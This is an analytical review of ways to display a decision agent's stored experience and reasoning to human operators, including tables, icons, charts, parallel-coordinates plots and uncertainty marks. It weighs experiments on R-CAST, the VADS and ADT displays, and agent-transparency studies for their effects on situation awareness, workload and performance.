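In a concept map, an arrow usually looks the same whether the link is certain or a guess, and the map doesn't show how well an experience matches the present situation. Concept maps also become crowded quickly, because twenty concepts form 190 pairs, any of which could have an arrow.

A network can also change as an agent learns. *Elucidating simulated equivalence responding through dynamic visualization of structural connectivity* (O’Sullivan, Brown and Ray) presents Affinity, a tool that draws a simulated learner's memory in real time. The simulation concerns relations that people derive without being taught them directly. For instance, someone who learns that A goes with B and B goes with C may also match A with C. Watching such links form can help researchers who study the simulation, but an operator who is also monitoring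 a city would probably need an alert when an important link changes.

### Tables, icons and charts

For the crowd example, a plain table may be the clearest form:

| Experience | 1. Near school | 2. Hostile activist | 3. Second crowd | 4. Second crowd large | 5. Moving together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | holds | holds | – | – | – |
| B | holds | – | holds | holds | **fails** |
| C | – | – | holds | – | **fails** |

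The operator can see that all of A's cues hold and that B's problem is cue 5. If nobody had reported on the crowds' movements, the cell could read "unknown", and the operator would know what to find out.

Tables take longer to read as the store grows. The order of the rows also matters, because people are likely to read the top row as a recommendation. Sorting by the number of satisfied cues puts B at the top, while sorting by the share of satisfied cues puts A there, so the table should show its sorting rule.

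The table cadets used in the city experiment listed threats, not experiences. It gave each threat's type, the size of any crowd, the activists involved and the buildings nearby. For cadets with an agent, it also coloured each threat red, yellow or green by priority. Fan and colleagues point out that cadets still faced difficult choices, because several threats could be red at once. The best one to deal with first was also not always red, since a threat might disappear before the squads reached it. A single colour can't show both how serious a threat is and whether there is still time to act on it.

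Icons can combine several attributes in a small space. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes icons from two projects. In IMPACT, one operator plans missions for a group of unmanned vehicles that protect a military base. A larger vehicle icon means a faster vehicle, and a fainter icon means that the agent's assessment of what the vehicle can do is uncertain. In the Autonomous Squad Member project, a small robot accompanies soldiers. Squares next to a battery symbol show the robot's predicted energy loss. One solid and one faint square mean that it will lose one level and may lose another.

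An icon for a stored experience could show the size of the crowd by its own size, hostility by its colour, and the squads sent by small bars. People can read such icons at a glance, but only after learning the code. Some codes are also easy to misread. For example, a person who hasn't been told that size means speed will probably think a larger vehicle icon means a larger vehicle.

The shape of a chart affects how quickly people can read several attributes. *Visualization Methods for Communicating Unmanned Vehicle Plan Status* (Behymer, Ruff and colleagues, 2015) compared a pie chart with a bar chart for showing whether a vehicle's plan was on track. Each slice or bar represented an attribute, such as fuel or arrival time. The width of the slice or bar showed the attribute's priority, and coloured segments showed whether its value was normal, slightly off or severely off. Twelve Air Force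 base employees each answered 192 questions about charts with three, five or seven attributes. The chart disappeared before the possible answers appeared, so participants couldn't work backwards from them.

The participants answered 97% of the questions correctly and were faster with the bar chart than with the pie chart. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.04), and they had no other task to attend to, but the result agrees with earlier research on graphs, which found that people judge lengths better than angles or areas. Comparing the priorities of two attributes took them longest, and charts with seven attributes generally took longer to read than charts with three.

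IMPACT's designers made a similar change. In their first experiment, they placed the pie charts for two plans one above the other, so participants had to compare the plans one feature at a time. For the second experiment, they put both plans on the same vertical scales. They also changed other parts of the display, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of the new chart.

### Parallel coordinates

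A *parallel-coordinates plot* has a vertical axis for each attribute and a line for each plan. The line crosses each axis at the plan's value for that attribute. If two lines cross between neighbouring axes, one plan is better on the first attribute and the other is better on the second. Behymer and colleagues describe a similar chart from the Air Force Research Laboratory. Its most important attributes are on the left, in the widest columns, and dashed lines mark the thresholds.

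This form suits the *option space*, the set of actions open to the agent now. It could also show stored experiences if their cues were numbers, such as the size of a crowd or its distance from a school. The present situation would be a bold line, and the operator would look for stored lines that follow it. This would work poorly with R-CAST's yes-or-no cues, because each line could meet an axis at only one of two points. Five cues would allow only 32 different lines, so many experiences would overlap.

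Behymer, Ruff and colleagues (2019) used a parallel-coordinates plot to test how many plans an agent should show. Each task had eight plans, which differed in points, time, fuel and the chance that an enemy would detect the vehicle. The plot showed either the plan with the most points, the four plans with the most points, the best plan for each of the four attributes, or all eight. Showing a single plan was significantly less effective than the other displays, in both performance and participants' opinions. None of the other three was clearly best. But participants had no time limit and could look up the hidden details, which may have narrowed the differences.

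The same Air Force research group ran a follow-up study with a 30-second limit on each choice. Twelve employees of an Air Force base used two simulated agents. The participants knew that one agent ranked the plans on all four attributes and the other ignored the risk of detection. They saw one, four or eight plans, but could always look up the figures for all eight by hovering the mouse over the screen.

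With the agent that ignored detection, participants scored lower when they saw one plan than four. They also took longest with one plan, probably because they had to keep looking up the others, and they rated it as the most work. They were fastest with four plans, but only about three seconds faster than with eight. Seven people preferred four plans, four preferred eight, and one person's preference depended on the agent. When participants could choose the display, they picked four plans more often with the thorough agent and eight more often with the other.

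Unexpectedly, with the thorough agent, the plans participants chose led to more detections when they saw all eight plans than when they saw one or four. Clutter, which some participants complained about, may have been the reason. But a random draw decided whether the enemy detected a vehicle, and there were only twelve participants, so the finding needs to be replicated.

The plots showed each plan's value on each attribute, but not how much weight the agent gave each attribute. Participants chose the plan the agent recommended only 35% of the time, and many wanted to know more about how it ranked the plans. Cha and colleagues describe a tool by Shaikh and Goodrich that lets users see and adjust such weights. Users mix red for speed, green for stealth and blue for safety on a palette, and the program plans a robot's route to match. In a preference study, people found the palette more appealing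 and easier to use than alternatives that included sliders. R-CAST's users could adjust the weights of cues in a similar way, though a preference study can't show whether people would set them well.

A parallel-coordinates plot also leaves the viewer to do any arithmetic that combines the axes. Suppose a plan earns nothing if it is detected. One plan is worth 25 points, takes 16 minutes and has a 50% chance of detection. Another is worth 10 points, takes 5 minutes and has a 17% chance of detection. The first earns 12.5 points on average, or about 0.8 a minute. The second earns 8.3 points, or about 1.7 a minute. If time is short and there are plenty of tasks, the second plan is about twice as good, but the first plan's higher position on the points axis stands out more.

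Research on expert decisions also suggests caution. *An Interactive Visualization System*, which presents a display for urban search and rescue commanders, cites Klein's finding that people under time pressure tend to consider one option at a time. A plot of eight plans encourages them to compare several at once. The Air Force experiments don't necessarily contradict Klein, because the tasks were abstract and the participants lacked the experience to recognise a good plan. An experienced officer might do better with one proposal and the stored experience behind it.

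### Design principles

Cha and colleagues recommend that any display follow thirteen principles from a textbook by the engineering psychologist Christopher Wickens and his co-authors. The right-hand column below applies them to an experience store.

| Principle | What it could mean for an experience store |
|---|---|
| Make the display legible | Use large, high-contrast labels for cues |
| Avoid relying on fine distinctions | Show similarity in a few distinct colours, not a gradual scale |
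| Allow for expectations | Make a failed cue stand out, because people tend to see what they expect |
| Use redundancy | Mark the matched experience by both colour and outline |
| Make different things look different | Emphasise the one cue that separates two similar experiences |
| Use realistic pictures | Draw a larger crowd as a larger crowd |
| Make movement natural | Move the present situation towards an experience as it comes to resemble it |
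| Reduce the cost of finding information | Keep the matched experience next to the city map |
| Put related information together | Show each cue beside its current value |
| Use more than one sense | Sound a tone when an expectancy fails |
| Don't rely on memory | Keep the expectancy on the screen until the action is over |
| Help people predict | Draw the crowd's expected path on the city map |
| Be consistent | Give each colour the same meaning everywhere |

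Applying all these principles at once takes care. For example, red is an obvious colour for a failed cue, but the cadets' table already used it for a high-priority threat. An operator who saw a red mark beside a crowd might not know whether to send squads or doubt the agent. Cha and colleagues stress that the principles leave designers a lot of freedom, and that a display has to suit the conditions in which people will use it.

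### Showing uncertainty

Percentages can show how sure an agent is, but people often misread them. Cha and colleagues point out that an increase from 50% to 55% raises the odds only from 1:1 to 1.22:1, while an increase from 95% to 99% raises them from 19:1 to 99:1. People tend to underestimate changes near the ends of the scale. In several experiments they cite, people given numerical probabilities decided no better, and sometimes worse, than people given words such as "likely".

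A match score can be even more misleading, because it isn't a probability. In the crowd example, both of A's cues hold, but a label of "100%" could suggest that dispersing the crowd is certain to work. The label "2 of 2 cues hold" would be more accurate.

Pictures can convey uncertainty more effectively than numbers. In a 2002 experiment by Finger and Bisantz, people had to identify objects as hostile, shown by a skull and crossbones, or friendly, shown by a dove. The icons were more degraded when the identification was less certain. People who saw only the degraded icons performed better than people who also saw probabilities. Riveiro and colleagues tested a display for identifying air threats that showed uncertainty about positions with circles and uncertainty about sensor readings with line thickness. People who used this display needed significantly fewer attempts to reach a final identification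 than people whose display had no uncertainty markings.

Giving the reason for the uncertainty also helps. IMPACT's second display marked uncertain values with hollow circles and explained the cause in yellow text level with them, such as unknown road conditions near a gate. Participants performed better with this information than without it. In the Autonomous Squad Member project, participants who saw the robot's goal, reasons and predicted outcomes had better situation awareness than those who saw less, but this advantage did not appear when the display also marked uncertainty. Cha and colleagues connect the difference between the two projects' results to the time available. A mission planner has a couple of minutes to consider why a forecast might be wrong, while someone monitoring a robot in the field needs to take in its status at a glance.

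An experience store involves several kinds of uncertainty, and each needs its own mark. A hollow symbol could show an unchecked cue, and a symbol that fades with age could show a cue that depends on an old report. On a similarity map, an unchecked cue means that the present situation could be in more than one place. If nobody knows whether the two crowds are moving together, the situation is either 0.4 or 0.2 from B. Three unchecked cues would allow up to eight positions, so a blurred patch would show the situation more accurately than a dot.

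A similarity map always has a nearest dot, even when the store contains nothing relevant. The designer could draw a ring around the present situation to mark the greatest distance at which a match is still worth considering. If the ring is empty, the operator can see that the agent has no good precedent. Because flat maps distort distances, the program should apply this limit to the calculated distances, not to the positions on the screen.

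### Which form suits which question

The table below matches each form to the question it seems best suited to answering. Most entries rest on design reasoning, and the others rest on experiments with vehicle plans or symbols, not stored experiences. R-CAST's researchers tested two complete displays with operators, the graphical VADS and the tabular ADT, but testing whole displays can't establish the merits of each form. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task* (2026) evaluates explanations by their effects on performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference, and a direct comparison of the forms could use the same measures.

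| Form | Question it answers best | Does the entry rest on experiments? |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity map | Which experiences resemble the present situation? | No |
| Tree with anchors | How specific is the match, and what would the agent fall back on? | No |
| Process chart | What is the agent doing now, and where can a person intervene? | No |
| Concept map | What knowledge lies behind a cue? | No |
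| Cue table | Which cues hold, fail or still need checking? | No |
| Icon | What is the status at a glance, and how certain is it? | Partly: experiments support degraded icons for uncertainty |
| Bar chart | Which attributes of a plan are off track? | Yes: twelve people read bars faster than pies |
| Parallel coordinates | How do the available plans compare? | Partly: two experiments favour showing several plans over one, but neither tested the plot against another form |

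## What happened when operators worked with R-CAST and its displays?

In most R-CAST experiments, people saw the agent's advice but not its stored experience. They are still relevant to the case for a display because they show where the advice helped people and where people may have followed it too readily. The researchers later compared two displays, the graphical VADS and the tabular ADT.

### Teams with and without agents

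In a 2005 experiment, teams defended an airport and a supply route. Six teams had three graduate students each. One student identified approaching units with a drone, one attacked enemies with a tank, and one delivered supplies by truck. In six other teams, agents played all three roles, and each team's one human member told the tank's agent how the approaching units were moving. Each team played nine scenarios at different speeds.

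The teams with agents destroyed significantly more enemies (p ≤ 0.001), and their lead grew as the game got faster. At top speed they still destroyed 36% of the enemies, while the mission was almost impossible for the all-human teams. The teams with agents had no significant lead in deliveries (p = 0.211). The person wasn't allowed to overrule the agent, so the experiment can't show how people handle advice and mainly shows that software copes with speed better than people do.

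In the simulated city, the cadets could accept or override what the agent proposed. Fan and colleagues compared ten teams of two people with ten teams of one person and two agents. In an all-human team, one member read the incoming reports, looked up missing details in a simulated intelligence database and alerted the other member. The other member chose which threats to deal with and sent the squads. In a team with agents, one agent did all the intelligence work, and the other advised the cadet who sent the squads.

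Each team played nine ten-minute scenarios, for 180 runs in total. The scenarios combined three levels of task complexity (six, nine or twelve active threats) with three rates of context switching (new reports every 15, 10 or 5 seconds, often about a different kind of threat). The averages below come from the published results for the nine scenarios.

| Measure | All-human teams | Teams with agents |
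|---|---|---|
| Performance score | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Insurgents captured | 59% | 75% |
| Roadside bombs removed | 16% | 25% |
| Crowds dealt with | 15% | 17% |
| Missed attention to nearby buildings | 55% | 32% |

The differences in performance score (p = 0.025) and missed attention (p < 0.001) are statistically significant. Fan and colleagues don't report separate tests for the three kinds of threat, but the agents seem to have helped far more with insurgents than with crowds. An insurgent was worth 100 to 200 points and a crowd at most 60. The aid coloured high-priority threats red, so it may simply have steered cadets towards the insurgents.

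The performance score is hard to compare between scenarios because its formula divides by the number of threats, so a team facing more threats scores lower even if it deals with the same share of them. When the number of threats rose from six to twelve, the average score of the teams with agents fell from 6.2 to 2.4, but the share of insurgents they captured fell only from 82% to 67%.

The agents' effect also varied significantly with the number of threats (p = 0.009). Teams with agents scored 26% higher than all-human teams when there were six threats, 29% higher with nine, and 15% higher with twelve, though the formula may account for part of this variation. The effect didn't vary significantly with the rate of context switching (p = 0.583).

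This is the opposite of the 2005 result, where the agents' lead grew under pressure. The results may differ because the 2005 agents carried out the actions themselves, while in the city a person still had to choose each target and issue each command. Better advice can't help much if the operator has no time to act on it, and the same would be true of a display of stored experience.

### What the city experiment could not separate

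Unlike the all-human teams, the teams with agents had an automated intelligence officer and an adviser for their operator. The experiment can't show how much each contributed. Fan and colleagues suggest a future study in which people fill both roles and each has an agent to help, and they expect such teams to do better than either kind they tested.

The advice also came only partly from stored experience. The intelligence agent used R-CAST's experience trees to decide what to pass on. The advising agent took the number of squads from a fixed table. If too few squads were free, it used a formula to decide whether to take some from another task:

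value = (target's points ÷ weighted number of units needed) × (time until the target disappears ÷ distance of the farthest unit)

The agent considered moving squads only if their value at the new target exceeded their value at the old one by a set factor. In an invented example, three squads are heading to a large crowd with a hostile activist, worth 50 points, when an insurgent worth 150 points appears. Capturing him also takes three squads, and each squad has a weight of 1. The crowd will remain for 120 seconds and the farthest squad is 20 units away from it, so the squads' value there is 50/3 × 120/20 = 100. The insurgent will disappear in 30 seconds and the farthest squad is 30 units away from him, so their value there is 150/3 × 30/30 = 50.

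The formula would leave the squads with the crowd. The cadet would see a high-priority insurgent but no proposal to divert anyone to him, and no explanation. This result depends on the agent's estimate of the time remaining, which the cadet might have had good reason to doubt. Showing the matched experience wouldn't have helped, because this part of the advice didn't come from one. A display needs to show the process behind each part of a recommendation, because in a system like R-CAST different parts can come from different processes.

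Even with twelve threats, where Fan and colleagues suspected overreliance, the aided cadets missed less than the all-human teams. The aided cadets' rate of missed attention rose from 26% with nine threats to 38% with twelve, while the all-human teams' rate fell only from 61% to 54%. Removing the aid would probably have made performance worse. Warning the cadets that the aid didn't account for the age of reports might have kept most of the benefit and avoided some of the errors.

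The paper concludes that agents like these can, to some extent, reduce cognitive load and improve situation awareness. The experiment measured neither directly, as it had no workload ratings or awareness questions, so these conclusions rest on the teams' results. It also had no trust questionnaire.

Each team played all nine scenarios in a row because the participants had little time, so practice or fatigue could also have affected the later scores. The researchers tested for correlation between successive scores and found it in only one team, but nine scores per team are not many for such a test.

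In 2006, Fan and colleagues published an earlier paper on the simulated city. It describes the same nine combinations of threats and reporting rates, again with reserve-officer cadets, so it shouldn't count as separate confirmation. They also found that agents significantly improved what teams could handle, and concluded that more demanding situations call for more competent teammates. They reported that the all-human sessions came first. If both papers describe the same sessions, the two groups also differed in when they took part, although the later paper says assignment to groups was random.

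### Knowing when the agent is likely to be wrong

Nobody had told the cadets about the weakness of the aid in the city. In their 2008 study of agent reliability, Fan and colleagues examined what happens when operators do know something about an agent's weaknesses. Sixty teams, each with one person and two agents, responded to battlefield threats in six ten-minute scenarios. The researchers studied the effects of two factors: whether the operator knew about the agent's reliability, and what share of the tasks the agent handled unreliably. After each scenario, the operators answered awareness questions and then rated their workload.

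Both factors significantly affected team performance and how often operators corrected inappropriate recommendations. Experienced operators also accepted significantly fewer inappropriate recommendations than inexperienced ones. The researchers concluded that even a minimal basis for understanding when to trust the agent leads operators to make better decisions about using it and to be more aware of the issues connected with its errors.

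The study's abstract does not report the sizes of these effects or the workload ratings, which would show whether operators had to work harder to use what they knew. It describes effects on trust in terms of performance and corrections. In Lee and See's terms, this is evidence about the operators' reliance on the agent, not their attitude to it.

The study concerned systematic failures, errors that recur under particular conditions. For such errors, knowing when they occur is much more useful than knowing how often. In an invented example, an aid makes 50 recommendations and 10 are wrong. All 10 errors are among the 15 recommendations about moving crowds. The operator has time to check 15 recommendations. If they know only that the aid is right 80% of the time, they might check 15 at random and would find three errors on average. If they know that it has trouble with moving crowds, they can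 check those 15 and find all 10 errors.

This gave the researchers a reason to show operators more about the agent. In an experiment, someone can tell operators where the agent is weak, but in the field, nobody may know. A display that shows what each recommendation is based on might let operators discover those weaknesses themselves. For example, if the screen showed that the agent was using a crowd's position from 15 seconds ago, an operator who saw the crowd moving on the map would know which advice to doubt.

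The 2008 study didn't test this further step, however. Operators who have been told about a weakness only have to remember it, whereas those who see the agent's reasoning have to notice the weakness while busy with other threats, and might need to see several errors before recognising what they have in common.

### The graphical display and the table

Hanratty and colleagues next extended R-CAST so that operators could view and interact with its knowledge while it was running. They had reserve-officer cadets from Pennsylvania State University use this version in a command-and-control simulation, and their 2009 paper presents early results.

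*Enhancing situation awareness with visual aids on cognitively-inspired agent systems* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2016) describes the two displays. The Visualization of Agent Decision Space (VADS) presents the attributes of targets graphically, with icons that each express several attributes. The Agent Decision Table (ADT) presents such attributes in a conventional table. The researchers asked operators questions about the situation in real time and used the answers to identify each display's strengths.

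The two papers probably describe the same experiment, though they are dated seven years apart. The nine people who wrote the chapter by Kim and colleagues also wrote the paper by Hanratty and colleagues, with one additional co-author. Another chapter compares a visualisation of an agent's decision space with a static alternative, also in a command-and-control simulation, which fits VADS and ADT. None of the three abstracts confirms that the data are the same, but it is safer to count them as one experiment until there is evidence of separate ones.

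It is also unclear how much of R-CAST's experience store VADS displayed. In 2009, *Leveraging visualization to improve sensemaking within a computational RPD model* proposed a similarity map of the store and announced an experiment for early that year. The timing suggests that VADS grew out of this proposal. However, Kim and colleagues describe icons for target attributes and do not mention similarity measures or dimension reduction in their abstract. VADS may have placed these icons on a similarity map, or the researchers may have changed the design. The results for VADS are therefore not evidence that similarity maps work.

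The display's name may therefore mislead, since a decision space in R-CAST holds experiences, not targets. An icon that shows a crowd's size and location describes the street, but operators would learn about the agent only if the icon also showed which of these attributes the agent had matched, and with which experience.

### Where icons helped and where words did better

Kim and colleagues found that icons showing several attributes were useful for overall situation awareness in most cases. This is plausible for an operator following a dozen targets, because finding the most urgent crowd in a table might require reading the size, the activists and the nearby buildings in every row. With an icon that combines these attributes, the operator can narrow the search to a few targets at a glance and then read the details.

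In some cases, such as recognising the ethnic affiliation of crowds, operators did better with simple text. The abstract doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that ethnic affiliation has no natural picture, whereas a larger icon can stand for a larger crowd. The designer has to choose a colour or symbol for each group, and the operator has to remember what each one means, which isn't necessary with words. If the question on the screen also names the groups in words, the table already gives the answer in the same form.

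A display could use an icon for size and urgency and a short written label for affiliation. Like affiliation, many cues in an experience store are categories, such as the type of building near a crowd or whether an activist is a friend or a foe. The result suggests that designers should write out at least some of these, even on a mainly graphical display. However, it is a single example, and different symbols might have worked better.

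The questions about ethnic affiliation also concern the crowds, not the agent. An operator could answer them all correctly without knowing why the agent recommended anything. The abstract does not indicate that any questions covered the agent's reasoning, so the advantage of icons may apply only to awareness of the street.

### How a changing display could help people form expectations

The researchers thought the visualisation would help operators form expectations, and they contrasted it with a static representation. A display that changes with the situation lets people see where events are heading, so they can anticipate the next step. Such a display should help most with the third level of situation awareness in Endsley's model.

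In an invented example, successive reports put a crowd with a hostile activist at 27, 30, 33 and then 36 people. The last report makes it a large crowd, which needs three squads instead of two. A table that lists only the size category would show "medium" three times and then "large", so the operator would learn about the change only after it had happened. An icon that grew with each report would let the operator see the change coming and move a third squad closer in advance.

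The same display could help an operator check the agent's expectancies. If the agent has matched e26, the experience about two converging crowds, an operator who sees the gap between the crowds widening may realise that the recognition is failing before the agent proposes anything new. For this, the display would have to show what the agent expects as well as how the crowds are moving.

A visible trend can also mislead operators. One scripted crowd in the simulated city walks to one point at full speed and then sets off for another at 60% of that speed. An operator who extended its first path in a straight line would have sent squads to the wrong place. Showing the agent's forecast beside the observed movement might reduce this risk, but only if the agent had information that the operator lacked. Fan and colleagues point out that R-CAST's agents in the city experiment couldn't predict movements,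 and that the cadets were better placed to do so from the map.

Operators performed better with the visualisation in certain scenario conditions, and the researchers considered this consistent with the benefits they had expected. Their published summary doesn't identify the conditions or give the size of the improvement. The result is stronger evidence if they predicted these particular conditions beforehand, because testing many conditions can produce a significant difference by chance. If there were nine conditions, as in the city experiment, nine independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one significant difference 37% of the time even if the displays were equally good.

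### Comparisons still to be made

VADS and ADT seem to have differed in at least two ways. VADS was graphical and changing, while ADT was tabular and probably static. The benefit could have come from the icons, the movement or both. A table that updated its figures and marked each rise with an arrow might have given operators the same warning about the growing crowd.

Both displays also gave operators information about the targets. None of the three abstracts mentions a group that received the agent's advice without either display, so the comparison can suggest which display is better, but not whether either one is better than the advice alone. The abstracts also don't report the number of participants, the accuracy of their answers or their workload.

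The table below lists comparisons that would separate these effects.

| Conditions to compare | Effect to isolate |
|---|---|
| The advice alone, and the advice with the matched experience | Seeing stored experience |
| The same information in icons and in a table, both updating | Graphical form |
| The same icons with and without updates | Movement |
| A display of the targets, and one that adds the cues the agent matched | Awareness of the agent |

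The abstracts report no measure of trust, although concern about overtrust was one of the motives for the research. Trust can't be inferred from better performance, because an operator might do better with VADS either because it helps them catch the agent's errors or because it shows the crowds so clearly that they stop consulting the agent. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenters would need to include some wrong recommendations, as the 2008 study's focus on unreliable tasks suggests, and record how often operators accepted the right ones and rejected the wrong ones with each display.

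## Does seeing an agent's reasoning improve situation awareness and performance?

Few experimenters have displayed an agent's stored experience, but many have varied how much of an agent's reasoning people can see. One group might see only the route a robot has chosen, while another also sees the hazards that led to the choice. The experimenters then compare how well each group understands the situation and performs its task.

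Some of these findings should carry over to stored experience. Anything added to a screen takes time to read, so the findings on workload, speed and the position of information should still apply. The lessons about how to test situation awareness should also apply.

The benefits are less certain to carry over to displays of stored experience. In one of these experiments, a robot sent messages explaining that it was turning left because there was an obstacle on the right. A person can check that reason against the scene. A person shown a stored experience sees a past situation instead, and still has to judge whether it is similar enough to the present one. Participants in the experiments below didn't have to make that judgement, so the results can't show how well people would make it, or whether a memorable past case would sway them too much.

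### What reviewers have found

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 studies from safety-critical fields, nine of them military. Transparency tended to help, but the effects depended on what people had to do with the agent.

| What people did | Awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the agent's proposals (6 studies) | Only one study measured it, with conflicting results | No change | Usually better at telling right proposals from wrong ones; mixed results for speed |
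| Supervised the agent and stepped in when necessary (5 studies) | Better or unchanged | Mostly lower, but higher in one study | Mostly better, with one clear exception |
| Only monitored the agent (6 studies) | Better in one study, otherwise no clear effect | Mixed | Only one study measured it and found no difference |

R-CAST's operators accept or override recommendations, so their work is closest to the first row. That row has the most encouraging evidence on performance but the least on awareness. The one study in that row that measured awareness had people plan missions for a helicopter and unmanned aircraft. Those who saw more of the agent's reasoning did better on SAGAT questions, which test what people know, but not on the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), in which people rate their own awareness. The reviewers suggest that SART may measure people's confidence in their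 awareness more than their awareness. This matters because several of the experiments below used only SART.

The reviewers also urge caution because 12 of the 17 studies used people with no expertise in the task, mostly students and local residents. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. The reviewers didn't try to combine the results into a single estimate because the studies reported their statistics so unevenly.

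In *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, Rajabiyazdi (2023) found 46 experiments eligible for a meta-analysis of transparency, 30 of which measured task performance. One of her analyses combined ten studies that tested the effect of showing one more type of information about the automation. She explains in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* that these ten studies don't show that transparency improves performance on average. Her method allowed the true effect to differ from study to study, so transparency may still help in some systems and do harm in others. She had not yet combined the results for situation awareness or workload, or checked for publication bias. If experimenters are more likely to publish positive results, the true average effect could be lower than her estimate.

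Rajabiyazdi's own experiment also found no evidence that showing students a machine-learning aid's reasons improved their performance, trust, reliance or workload. The 24 chemical engineering students used the aid to estimate whether parts of a hydraulic system needed replacing. They saw which sensor readings had weighed most in its conclusion, the rules it had followed, or both.

A broader analysis of 81 studies by Sargent, Walter and Wickens, also from 2023, is more positive. It links transparency to more accurate use of automation, without slower decisions or higher perceived workload. The reviews may disagree partly because they count different things as performance. Seeing an agent's reason for a proposal can directly help someone decide whether to accept it, but may do little for someone who has to spot targets or steer a robot.

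*Deciphering Automation Transparency*, a 2025 paper on an Australian experiment, similarly reports that additional information improved performance only when a recommendation came with it. This is fairly encouraging for R-CAST, where the matched experience would always accompany a recommendation, but less so for a display that lets operators browse the stored experiences and draw their own conclusions.

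### Questions that only some people can answer

An experiment on the Autonomous Squad Member, the soldiers' robot, shows how much can depend on the choice of awareness questions. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, had 45 students watch the robot's progress on a map. The students were in three groups of 15:

- The *status* group saw only the current state of the robot's resources, such as its battery and communications.
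- The *zones* group also saw coloured zones where shelling, terrain or radio conditions would help or hinder the robot.
- The *forecast* group saw all of this, plus the resources the robot expected to have at the end and markings for uncertainty.

Each student answered eight questions 18 times over six scenarios. The table shows their average scores.

| Question | Status | Zones | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
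| Which resources are green (in good condition)? | 92% | 86% | 87% |
| Which resources went down last? | 79% | 87% | 76% |
| Which resource is the least concern? | 82% | 78% | 77% |
| How many times have you stopped to answer questions? | 63% | 73% | 68% |
| When did the robot's status last change? | 60% | 63% | 64% |
| How many hazard zones are visible? | 61% | 88% | 89% |
| What type of hazard did the robot last go through? | 37% | 79% | 81% |
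| Why did the resources go down? | 31% | 86% | 79% |

The last three questions are about hazards, which the status group couldn't see. Boyce and colleagues thought it unfair to count these questions, so they dropped them from the comparison of all three groups. They also dropped the question about stops, for statistical reasons. On the remaining four questions, the groups averaged 78%, 78% and 76%. A combined test showed a difference somewhere in the scores (p = 0.014), but no follow-up comparison between groups was significant. The forecast group did no better than the zones group (p = 0.978).

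So the zones more than doubled people's scores on why the robot was losing resources if the hazard questions count, but made no difference if they don't. Answers to the hazard questions show that people could read the zones and remember them. Answers to the other questions show that reading the zones didn't noticeably distract people from the robot's status. Neither result shows that people would have made better decisions, because the experiment didn't include any decisions for them to make.

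An experiment on stored experience would face the same problem. If the experimenter asks which experience the agent matched, participants with any readable display of the store will do better than those without one. It would be fairer to ask something that all participants could in principle answer from what they had seen, such as what the agent will recommend if a second crowd turns back. Participants who can see the matched experience should answer this better, but only if they have understood it.

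The students' comments suggest that more information can also crowd out useful information. When Boyce and colleagues asked which parts of the display were useful, 11 people in the zones group named the zones. In the forecast group, only three named the zones, twelve named the current status icons, and nobody named the forecast icons. This group had the fullest display but seems to have relied on its simplest part. The experiment had only 15 people in each group, and the researchers regard it as a pilot study.

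Selkowitz and colleagues got a clearer result in later work on the same robot. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, people who saw more of the robot's reasons, forecasts and uncertainty had better comprehension and projection, the second and third levels of awareness. They also looked at the display for longer at a time, which suggests they were processing more information. But in another experiment on the robot, adding the factors behind its reasons produced no further gain in awareness.

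Experimenters also found little evidence that knowing more about the robot helped people spot targets around it. This fits the distinction between awareness of the agent and awareness of its surroundings.

### Where the information is on the screen

The clear exception in the review's table is *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019), which reports three experiments with licensed operators in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The first two concerned automation of individual components, such as a valve controller or an interlock that blocks an unsafe action. In the third, an agent took over whole procedures and started the plant from cold while the operators supervised it.

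In the first two experiments, the transparent version showed automatic activity next to the relevant component, on the displays operators already used. Operators could also open separate displays for details. With this version, they responded faster to faults, detected more deviations in the plant and completed more of their goals. They also found the work less complex.

The second experiment comes close to isolating the effect of giving operators a reason. Some operators heard spoken messages that identified the failed equipment and the cause of the failure. Others heard only which equipment had failed, or heard nothing. Operators rated their awareness higher when the messages included the cause. In the first experiment, where the feedback covered only what had failed, the transparent version made no difference to rated awareness. SART relies on self-ratings, so the operators may have gained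 more confidence than knowledge, but their better fault detection suggests they gained at least some knowledge.

In the third experiment, the transparent version added two displays that showed which step the agent was on, what it had done, what it would do next and any alerts. Without them, operators had to work out what the agent was doing from the plant's own readings. The displays didn't improve operators' awareness or workload, or help them achieve their goals. Operators who had the displays also detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked its systems less.

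Van de Merwe and colleagues offer two explanations in their review. The operators may not have had the capacity to monitor both the plant and the agent, and the separate displays may have drawn their attention away from the plant. The experiments can't show which explanation is right, because the third experiment changed both the kind of automation and where the information appeared. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude only that designers shouldn't assume that the benefits for component-level automation extend to agents.

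A full display of an experience store resembles the displays in the third experiment, since operators would have to monitor it beside the map. A short label next to a crowd, listing the cues the agent matched, resembles the displays in the first two. If the position of the information explains the difference, the label is the safer design. If the kind of agent explains it, the label may not help either, because an operator supervising an agent that runs everything has less reason to look at any single decision.

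### The cost in time and workload

Showing an agent's reasoning rarely makes people feel they are working harder. Only two of the studies in the 2022 review found an increase in workload. One was the squad-member experiment in which people looked at the display for longer. The students in that experiment rated their workload between 37 and 41 out of 100, with no significant difference between groups. In the other study, people supervised a robot in a maze, and those who had more text to read rated their workload higher, mainly for physical demand.

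Seeing an agent's reasoning may instead slow people down. In a 2024 experiment, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship navigators to interpret an automatic system for avoiding collisions and groundings (*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*). The navigators saw 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. Four versions of the display gave different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

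More transparency improved the navigators' awareness without increasing their workload. But when the display included the system's reasoning, they took longer to understand its decisions and plans. A workload questionnaire may not detect this delay, because people can spend longer on a task without finding it harder.

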